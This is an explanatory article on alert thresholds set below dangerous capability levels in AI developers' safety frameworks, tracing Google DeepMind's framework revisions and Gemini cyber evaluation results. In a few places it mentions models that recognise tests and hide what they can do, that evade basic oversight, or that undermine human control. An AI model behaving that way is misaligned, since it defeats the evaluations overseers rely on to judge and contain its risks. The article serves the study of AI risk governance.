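# Alert thresholds set below dangerous AI capabilities, and the time they leave to build safeguards

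## What an alert threshold is and why it sits below the danger level

An alert threshold is a test result, or a finding by experts, that an AI developer sets below the level of capability it considers dangerous. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer begins building safeguards, so that they are ready before a stronger model becomes dangerous. Several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have adopted some version of this idea since 2023, and Google DeepMind's is the most explicit. The scheme works only if the alert comes early enough for the developer to finish the safeguards in time.

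### Dangerous capabilities and the danger level

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because the model acts against its developer's intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including finding and exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people, building other AI systems and helping someone acquire a weapon. It gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the scale. General training can produce these abilities alongside useful ones even when developers don't intend it, and often without anyone predicting it, which is a large part of the reason for testing.

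Many models have these abilities to some degree, so a developer has to decide how much is too much. That limit is the danger level, the capability at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Developers usually judge it by uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with what they could do without it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) drew one line at the point where access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. A model fell below that line if it gave out information about biological weapons that no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Google DeepMind calls its danger levels critical capability levels (CCLs). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the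 company's researchers find these levels by tracing the routes through which a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum capability it would need to play a part.

A danger level describes the harm a model could cause in the world, which can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic noted that better defences against biological or cyber attacks, or wider availability of the dangerous information, could move a model back below the danger level. It ruled out in advance reclassifying a model because competitors' models were already just as dangerous.

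### Why safeguards cannot wait

Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, for instance by training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Security safeguards stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols. Before anyone inside or outside the company uses such a model, the developer needs to be sure that users cannot get that help. The developer needs security good enough to prevent theft of the weights even earlier, before it builds the model.

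A developer that waits to test the finished model may learn too late that it needed stronger security before training. If the model is past the danger level, the developer can prevent misuse by customers by withholding the release. But the weights already exist, and a thief who copied them could remove the model's refusals with further training. Anthropic estimated that this would almost certainly cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training cost.

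Good security also takes time to build. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it was still preparing the measures required at its next level, including security strong enough that hacker groups and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It expected this work to take substantial effort, investment and planning. METR thought adequate protection for the most extreme capabilities might require major advances in basic science, and that it would be hard to predict how long those would take.

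A developer without safeguards can stop training until it has them, and both documents keep a pause as the fallback. But pauses are expensive, and METR conceded that less cautious developers may continue while a cautious one pauses. An early alert can shorten the pause or make it unnecessary.

### A model tested every three months

Suppose a developer tests its best model on the first day of each quarter. Its early warning evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities with laboratory problems scored out of 100, and the developer uses the score to judge how close the model is to the danger level. Its biosecurity experts believe that a model that scores 80 could give a novice real help with a pathogen, so 80 is their best guess at the danger level. The model's score rises by 5 points a month. The engineering time, which is the time needed to design, build, test and deploy adequate safeguards,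 is four months.

The developer sets its alert at 60. The 20 points between the alert and the danger level of 80 are the safety buffer, and the three months between tests are the testing interval. Lead time is the time from the day the developer notices the alert to the day the model reaches the danger level. At 5 points a month, the model crosses the buffer in four months, which is exactly the engineering time. But the lead time can be shorter than that, because the developer may not notice that the model has passed 60 until the next test.

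| Case | Work on safeguards begins | Model reaches danger level | Lead time | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert; model scores 46 on 1 January | 1 October | 25 July | None | 1 February |
| Alert at 60; model scores 46 on 1 January | 1 April | 25 July | 16 weeks | 1 August |
| Alert at 60; model scores 44 on 1 January | 1 July | 7 August | 5 weeks | 1 November |

Without an alert, the model is dangerous and unprotected for six months. With an alert at 60, a model that scores 46 in January passes the threshold a few days before the April test, and the safeguards arrive a week after the model becomes dangerous. A model that starts two points lower scores 59 in April, so it doesn't trigger the alert until the July test, when it scores 74, and the safeguards arrive twelve weeks late. The weaker model leaves the developer worse off because most of the buffer is used up between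 two tests.

Developers measure the interval between tests in effective compute as well as in calendar time. Effective compute is a single measure of training scale that combines computing power, data and algorithmic improvement. A company that scales up faster has to test more often when the interval is set in effective compute.

### What a score can show

The 80 in the example is an estimate, because the danger lies in what a person could do with the model's help, while the test measures answers to a set of problems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt, separates the two. Its "hazardous capability thresholds" describe abilities such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its "early warning thresholds" are benchmark scores set low enough that a developer can be confident a model scoring below them has not reached the hazardous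 capability. The template also calls for a best estimate of how a model with that capability would score, which corresponds to the 80.

A score below the alert threshold is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, provided that any dangerous model could do the tasks. A score above it is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79 per cent for human experts and 73.1 per cent for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI still rated the model "medium", below "high" and "critical", because it could help experts plan the use of known biological threats.

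### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when a model has reached the alert level but the test does not show it. Suppose the test scores are 20 points too low for the earlier model that starts the year at 46. In July the model's true level is 76, but it scores 56. The alert comes in October, nearly ten weeks after the model has passed the danger level, so the developer has no lead time.

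Low scores often result from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. METR (2024), which described its evaluation protocol as only a conservative early warning, cautioned that testers can easily get a misleading result without deliberate elicitation. Even with some effort, it added, they may not know whether much stronger abilities would emerge under other conditions. Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Safety training can also lower scores, because a model may refuse a test question that it could have answered. Anthropic told its testers to take care not to mistake refusal for inability.

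Tests will miss some capabilities however much testers prompt the model. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that certain abilities emerge only at greater scale, so weaker models give little hint of them. A model that recognises a test could also behave well until the test ends. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky more broadly doubt that people could recognise a superintelligent model fast enough to make a difference, because it would outsmart anything they devised. A wider buffer helps when a test underestimates a capability by a roughly known amount, but it helps little against a model that hides what it can do.

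A false alarm is the opposite error: the score reaches the alert although the model is far below the danger level. The developer then spends months on safeguards that nobody yet needs, and it may restrict a harmless model. Restrictions can also withhold benefits. METR expected abilities relevant to biological weapons to arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as help with medical research, and Dragan and colleagues accepted that stronger safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access. METR was also unsure whether anyone would manage to build tests that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

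If the invented developer lowers its alert from 60 to 50, it adds two months to the buffer but also catches more harmless models. An alert that every new model sets off gives no information about which ones are dangerous. But an alert that comes too late is worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to err on the low side, up to a point. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, if a model triggered the test before safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and resume training. If a model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene its leadership to decide whether to delete them.

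### Where the idea came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers can study weaker models for early warning signs before a large training run, and test at regular intervals during the run. They asked for tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow a capability as it approached a possible danger threshold. They did not say how far below the threshold anyone should start to act.

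A responsible scaling policy commits an AI company not to deploy a model that shows certain dangerous capabilities, or train stronger ones, until certain safeguards exist. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and it credits the Alignment Research Center with the original suggestion. Because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests are slow, Anthropic worried about "overshooting" the capability that concerned it. It therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below that capability, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

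A model just short of the alert at one test could be almost four times further on at the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger level. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. It did not explicitly allow time to build safeguards. If they were not ready, training would stop. That text is no longer in force. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

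OpenAI, which published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, wanted to develop the science before it was needed. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI described a plan to forecast how each risk would develop so that the company could prepare safety and security measures in advance.

The idea entered an international agreement in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also agreed to assess whether a model has breached those thresholds, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach", according to the archived copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This calls for something like an early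 warning evaluation. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company decides how close to a threshold is too close and how often to check.

### What fixes the size of the buffer

How far below the danger level a threshold should sit depends on four quantities: the speed of progress, the testing interval, test error and engineering time. Faster progress shortens the time a buffer provides. If the model in the example had gained 10 points a month, its 20-point buffer would have lasted two months instead of four. The testing interval determines how much of the buffer can be used up between tests. In 2023, Anthropic expected that higher danger levels might require a test at every doubling of effective compute. Test error can use up the whole buffer unnoticed, as it did with the test that read 20 points low. The engineering work on safeguards has to fit into the time that remains.

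## Google DeepMind's rules for alerts, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave numbers for both the testing interval and the safety buffer. The company has revised the framework three times since, and no later version contains either number. Google DeepMind now decides for itself how often to test, where to set an alert and what to do when a model reaches one. The newest version it lists is 3.1, from April 2026.

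### From capability level to response plan

The basic steps of the procedure stayed the same from 2024 to 2026. Google DeepMind first defines a critical capability level (CCL), its term for a danger level. One of the seven CCLs from 2024 described a model that could enable an amateur to carry out severe cyber attacks, such as attacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

The company then designs early warning evaluations for that CCL and chooses the result that will count as an alert. The alert has to come early enough that no model can go from below it to the CCL before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind adds scaffolding to the models it tests, meaning software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, because the systems people build with the model will probably have it too.

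When a model reaches the alert, staff work out how close it is to the CCL, bring in internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan can be lighter. In the 2025 versions of the rules, it could call for extra tests, and in the current version it can call for a different alert threshold.

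An alert doesn't stop a release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a Google model that had crossed the alert for the CCL on help with cyber attacks but had reached neither of the company's two cyber CCLs. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has stated explicitly that a model below every CCL poses an acceptable level of severe risk, so the company may keep developing and deploying it. The glossary in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the response plan as a way to prepare for later models.

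### The sixfold rule

In version 1.0, the company aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

A footnote set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. The company would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming that close to the CCL. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The alert would have to go off by 100 units. A model at 99 units might not set it off, but the company would test again by 594 units (six times 99), just before the model became dangerous.

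The rule guarantees a test between the alert and the CCL, but not a minimum time to build safeguards, because the buffer is no larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy left a little time for safeguards by testing more often.

The rule also required Google DeepMind to be confident about the distance to a level that no model had yet reached, but the company did not explain how it would measure that distance. It planned to forecast when models would reach the CCLs, which could have helped it convert a sixfold gap into months. The list of future work in version 2.0 does not include this plan.

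### Tests without a fixed schedule

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) introduced the term "alert threshold". The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. If the safety buffer no longer seemed adequate given the rate of progress, the company might test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

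One argument for this flexibility is that a fixed interval becomes too long when progress speeds up, and a company that notices this should be free to respond. But the new wording made the rule harder to check. Under version 1.0, an outsider who knew the effective compute of two successive models could tell whether Google DeepMind had missed a test. The new wording gives no number, so outsiders have to trust the company's view that the buffer is adequate.

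In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied the tests to releases. The company carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It does another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

Version 3.1 adds a lighter review of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved typically after further training. Staff look at general benchmark scores and other features of the model to decide whether it needs a full assessment. They may also run shortened early warning evaluations.

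An alert still has to warn of a CCL that a model might reach before the next full assessment. But nobody can know how much stronger the next frontier model will be, so the buffer has to cover a jump of unknown size. A test at the first external deployment also comes late for security, because the weights already exist by then. The lighter checks may catch a dangerous model sooner, but they are mainly meant to compare a new version with one the company has already assessed. Google DeepMind's rules also let it skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk.

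### Who or what sets off the alert

In the first two versions, alerts were based on test results. Version 3.0 made an exception for the CCLs on machine learning research, which concern models that speed up or automate AI development. Google DeepMind reasoned that its misuse tests must be conservative because an attacker may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, but it did not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore judge how close a model is to these CCLs directly from evidence that the model has sped up Google DeepMind's research, and it may base the alert on that evidence instead of a test score.

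Version 3.1 extends this freedom to every CCL, so alerts may now draw on test results, expert assessments and other sources of information. Experts can notice a danger that a set of test questions misses, so the change could prevent some missed alarms. But an expert's view that a model isn't yet close enough to trigger an alert is much harder for readers to check than a published test score and threshold.

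The glossary of version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier than our CCLs". A sixfold difference in effective compute is more than marginal. The wording may just be imprecise, since the main text still requires the alert to come before the next full assessment. But it is the document's only remaining indication of the buffer's size.

### Moving an alert

Once a model has set off an alert, every stronger model will probably set it off too. If a model was still far from the CCL, Google DeepMind's 2025 rules called for more assessments to show when it needed stronger safeguards. Under version 3.1, the response plan may instead include updating the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate", if Google DeepMind judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL.

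Version 2.0 already allowed the company to adjust thresholds, but only to deal with progress that was too fast for the buffer, a problem that calls for an earlier alert. The 2026 clause deals with an alert that came too soon. The natural remedy is to set the alert later, although the text doesn't specify a direction.

The hypothetical developer in the previous section set its alert at 60 because its experts put the danger level at 80. Suppose a model then scores 62, and the experts look more closely and decide that the danger begins at 100. The developer could move the alert to 80. If the new estimate is right, this keeps the 20-point buffer and avoids months of unnecessary work. But if the first estimate was right, the new alert will go off just as a model becomes dangerous, and the developer will have no lead time.

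Google DeepMind doesn't require an outside opinion before it moves an alert. It also doesn't require a pause, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did when safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to publish the old and new thresholds either. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether it moved the alert for a good reason or for its own convenience.

### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 also introduces tracked capability levels (TCLs) for significant risks that appear below a CCL. Flynn, King and Dragan explained in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), their announcement of version 3.0, that the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

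TCLs and alert thresholds both sit below a CCL, but an alert means that a later model may become dangerous, while a TCL marks harm that the current model could already do on a smaller scale. When a model reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and must find it acceptable before deploying the model externally. It doesn't have to write a safety case, the fuller, reviewable argument that it requires at a CCL.

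There are two TCLs so far. The CBRN TCL covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. It could lengthen the lead time before the CCL, since building safeguards against smaller attacks also contributes to safeguards against larger ones. How much it contributes depends on the distance between the two levels. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the TCLs but complained that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

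The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand the setting it runs in. Both 2025 versions had a CCL for "instrumental reasoning" with almost the same definition. In version 3.0 that CCL was only illustrative and had no rule on acceptable risk, so the move to a TCL is less of a downgrade than it looks. Google DeepMind now promises periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches the level, and extra safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable.

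Google DeepMind has no TCL for cyber attacks or harmful manipulation. It defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model could reach a TCL without an earlier alert to start work on safeguards, although early warning evaluations measure how close the model is.

### Choosing safeguards late

Version 3.1 lets Google DeepMind wait, even after an early alert, until a model reaches a TCL or CCL to choose specific safeguards in light of the threats at that time. The company cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. In 2024 it had planned to apply appropriate safeguards to models that reached the alert.

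Google DeepMind's list of possible deployment safeguards includes monitoring, user verification and payments to people who report flaws. A company can build these general systems after an alert and settle the details later, when it knows more about how attackers work. It has less reason to leave its security plans undecided, because Version 3.1 recommends the same standard, security level 2+, for every misuse CCL. The measures may include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and dedicated insider-threat teams, and the company could start on all of them as soon as an alert goes off.

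The alert gives the company no extra time for work it postpones until the model reaches the CCL. Suppose the hypothetical developer needs one of its four months to choose safeguards and three to build them. If it starts choosing only when the model reaches the danger level, the safeguards will be four months late, however early the alert came. Withholding the model for those four months would not protect its weights, or prevent misuse of a model already on sale that turns out to be more capable than the developer thought.

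### When safeguards are not ready

Google DeepMind has changed its position on safeguards that are not ready in time more than any other part of the framework. In 2024 it wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps with the same aim, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit both sentences and instead set conditions for accepting the risk.

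| Version | When the rule applies | Further development | Deployment outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Model reaches an alert | Hold, or other steps so that no model reaches a CCL without appropriate security | Hold, or other steps so that no model at a CCL goes out without appropriate safeguards |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Model reaches an alert | Response plan may include a hold | Response plan may include a hold; general release at a CCL needs an approved safety case |
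| 3.0 (September 2025) | Model reaches a misuse CCL | Security meets the recommended level, or the company judges it adequate | Same security condition, plus an approved safety case |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Model reaches a misuse CCL or TCL | Same security condition | Same security condition, plus approval of the remaining risk, with a safety case at a CCL |

The rule on deployment has become firmer in one respect. Version 2.0 required a safety case only before general release to the public. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to external deployments more widely and, for models that could speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside the company. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for acceptable risk with the words "for example", which version 3.1 omits.

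Google DeepMind can keep training a model at a misuse CCL without deployment safeguards, provided its security is adequate. The company may judge security adequate if it matches what others apply to models of similar capability, which is a low standard if competitors protect their weights badly. Further development of a model that fails the security condition presumably has to wait, but the company no longer specifies what happens to such a model.

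The rule also applies later than it used to. In the first two versions, a hold could begin at the alert, before the model reached the danger level, and could give a late safeguards team time to catch up. Under version 3.1, a team can still start work at the alert, but if it falls behind, no rule holds the model back until the model reaches a TCL or CCL.

### What critics asked for in 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers who follow AI companies' safety policies, reviewed version 1.0 when it appeared. Both thought it better than nothing but weak. Stein-Perlman found the testing plans reasonable, but he mainly objected that the company stated aims and made no commitments. The company described several levels of safeguard without saying which test result would require which level. Most of the CCLs seemed very high to him, but he thought nobody could call them too high until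 the company had matched them with safeguards.

Mowshowitz objected that the gap between tests was too large, comparing it with a factor of four at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. He argued that a larger gap makes a company rely more on its theory that abilities grow smoothly with scale. He welcomed the three-month check on fine-tuning but saw no reason to think that checks scheduled by calendar time would reliably reveal problems.

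Later versions address several of these points. When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each CCL, which partly made the missing link between dangers and safeguards. That version also widened biological risk to all of CBRN and added a section on models that deliberately undermine human control, a risk Mowshowitz had wanted the company to be checking for already. He had also noticed that persuasion was missing, and version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 also partly covers use inside the company and testing after release, both of which Stein-Perlman had asked about.

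Stein-Perlman had also found no promise to publish results or to announce when a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind now publishes long reports on individual models, including the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its newest frontier model, has separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN risk and sections on independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) approved of the report's 217 pages but often could not tell what its scores meant. The framework still does not require publication. Version 3.1 includes only an aim to inform governments, and only when a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

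By contrast, Google DeepMind removed its figure for the gap between tests. It also published less about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan after an alert, and later versions name none. The GovAI review of version 3.1 found no account of who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree, and no commitment on when outside experts would take part.

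Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, would move in September from Google DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the teams that build the models, but it also puts them in a department that has its own interest in how governments view an alert.

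## How tests decide that an alert has been reached

Google DeepMind's alert for cyber attacks has the longest public record of the company's alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 2025, and the company has since reported on four more models. It tested the models with a set of hacking exercises, which showed clearly that the alert had been reached but were much less useful for judging how far each model still was from the danger level.

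### How exercises stand in for attacks

The alert warns of a critical capability level (CCL) called Cyber Uplift Level 1. Under the rules in force in mid-2025, a model reached this level if its help could cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Testing that directly would mean staging such attacks with and without the model, so Google DeepMind instead tests the model for the skills an attacker would need.

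Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the test, which the company calls the "key skills" benchmark. Its researchers used expert advice and information about real attackers to choose a representative set of attacks, then identified four skills that those attacks require. Reconnaissance means finding useful information about a target. Tool development means writing software for an attack, and tool usage means working with existing hacking tools. Operational security means staying hidden during and after the attack.

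An outside company supplied 48 challenges that call for these skills. Eight are easy (the level of a college student), 28 medium (a graduate student) and 12 hard (an experienced security professional). In each, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. A simple program prompts the model to plan and revise its plans, and lets it run commands and Python scripts.

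The model gets many attempts at each challenge (Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 30 and 50), and the challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. This generous rule suits an early warning because a real attacker can also try many times and may need only one success. However, failed attempts on a real target can reveal the attacker.

Google DeepMind compares the results with its alert threshold. Cybersecurity experts then decide whether the model has reached the CCL itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the experts look at the scores and at records of individual attempts, which show where a model got stuck.

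To interpret the scores, the company needs a rough idea of how much each skill is worth to an attacker. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had studied at least ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

A model can be excellent at one skill and still save an attacker little. If writing malicious software accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of an attack and a model makes that part free, the attack still costs 60 per cent of what it did before. To cut the cost tenfold, the model would have to remove 90 per cent of the total across all phases.

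### The first alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google found the result on the hard challenges surprisingly high. It concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical capability level (CCL), because it still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks. Google thought a later revision might reach the CCL "in the next few months", so it planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

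Google's older hacking tests would have been little help. In December 2023, the first Gemini models could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning, according to *Gemini* (2023). By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the older tests' 76 easy challenges and 11 of 13 medium ones, but only 1 of 13 hard ones. Gemini 2.0 had done about as well, so these tests hardly distinguished the two generations. The key skills benchmark had more challenges that the models could solve, and showed a clear improvement at all three levels of difficulty.

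The company published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but not the alert threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model passed it narrowly or comfortably. It was slightly more open about its test for automated AI research, which uses machine learning tasks that take a person several hours. It set that alert above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 on these tasks, where 1 represents a good human solution. The model was still below the alert threshold, which the card doesn't give either.

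### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind judged all four models in this table to be past the cyber alert and below the CCL.

| Model | Date of results | Framework version | Hard key skills challenges solved | End-to-end attacks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 2.0 | 6 of 12 | Test not yet in use |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 | 4 of 12 | Test not yet in use |
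| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | No score in model card | No score in model card |

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, also set off the separate CBRN alert. It was no worse at hacking than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it solved fewer hard challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in June. Since then, Google DeepMind had made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder. Deep Think did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised benchmark.

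Gemini 3 Pro then solved nearly all the hard challenges. In two of its eleven successes, it had found an unintended shortcut. The experts read the records, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, and counted both as solved. The model completed none of a new set of 13 simulated attacks that it had to carry out from start to finish. Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

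Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, and Google DeepMind again placed it between the alert and the CCL. The company also tested it in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power for each answer. This didn't make the model more capable, and the results were considerably worse once the company included the cost of the computing. That cost matters because an attacker who spends as much on computing as they save on labour saves no money overall.

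The finding on Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. According to the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in a review by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL, where "unmitigated" means without added safeguards. Any model past the alert could be described as approaching the CCL. The company's Gemini 3 Pro report used a clearer label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for a model that it could not show to be below that level. The Argon summary may mean the same thing or something weaker.

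Google's behaviour suggests it took the risk seriously. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that when Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, it limited access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's cyber abilities. Google planned a wider release once early testers had helped improve the safeguards.

### How much lead time the alert gave

Google hasn't published when it first noticed the alert, and perhaps no model has reached the CCL yet, so outsiders can only estimate the lead time.

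The best available starting date is 17 June 2025, the date on Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The company may have known some weeks earlier, because it tested a version labelled 05-06, apparently for 6 May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, postponed the detailed technical report until after the general release of the 2.5 series.

In February 2026 Google assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro as still below the CCL, so the lead time was at least about eight months. If Argon was the first model to reach the CCL, the lead time was about 15 months, or somewhat less if Google had a finished version long before the announcement. Outsiders waited a little longer for an explanation, until Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. If Argon is still below the CCL, the lead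 time has not ended.

Even eight months is longer than the "next few months" Google gave in its warning. An early warning should err on the side of coming too soon, and Google used some of the time to put safeguards against cyber misuse in place by August 2025.

However, the estimate depends on a danger level that was redefined in September 2025, when version 3.0 of the framework replaced the tenfold cut in the cost of attacks with uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording ties the level more closely to real damage but contains no number. A model that cut costs tenfold without adding much expected harm would have reached the old level but not the new one. Nobody outside the company can say whether Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have met the 2025 definition.

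Google DeepMind has also announced Gemini 4 Carbon as its next frontier model. Under the current rules, its first release outside the company requires a new risk assessment.

### Why a nearly perfect score says little about the buffer

A test is saturated when models solve almost everything in it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, so a slightly better model might solve all 12, and so might a model far beyond the CCL. The test can still show that a model has reached the alert threshold, because that only requires passing a fixed score. But it can't show how much of the safety buffer is left.

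The challenges also test one bottleneck at a time, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. In a real attack, the model would have to find a way in, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then break into a second machine. Google DeepMind expected the original challenges to become inadequate and commissioned the harder set from the same outside company. The 13 challenges in the harder set require several such steps in a row, and together cover all seven main kinds of attack chain in Google DeepMind's testing framework.

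The harder set has the opposite weakness, because a score of zero shows that a model can't complete these attacks but not how close it is to completing them. Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of the easier set and zero on the harder one, so the tests gave little information about where its ability lay between the two. The company had the same problem in June 2025, when two of its older tests were too easy and the third was too hard.

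A score on multi-step attacks can also rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has four stages, which the model must complete in a single attempt, and the model has the same chance of completing each one. It gets 75 attempts, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the key skills benchmark.

| Chance of completing each stage | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 75 attempts | Expected score out of 13 |
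|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.81% | 46% | 5.9 |
| 40% | 2.56% | 86% | 11.1 |

If a model's success rate at each stage of an attack doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, its score barely changes. If the rate doubles again, the score jumps from one or two to eleven. Real attacks won't follow this arithmetic exactly, since some stages are harder than others. But a developer that counts only completed attacks may see scores of zero until shortly before the test is saturated. Counting completed stages would give earlier notice, and the experts who read the records can do something like this informally.

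Another problem with using the harder set to show that a model is below the CCL is that the set measures what the model can do alone, while Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns the help it gives to human attackers. A person could take over at the stage where the model fails. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google wrote that a poor result on its older tests could rule out full automation of an attack but not substantial help, because the tests left out some phases in which a model might speed up a human. The new set covers a wider range of attacks, but the objection still applies, because a model that completes three stages out of four scores zero even though it may have done most of an attacker's work.

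For this reason, the zero result matters less than the experts' assessment of the attempts. Outside testers also examined Gemini 3 Pro and found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still weaker on hard ones. The company considered this consistent with its own results.

### Attempts, tools and further training

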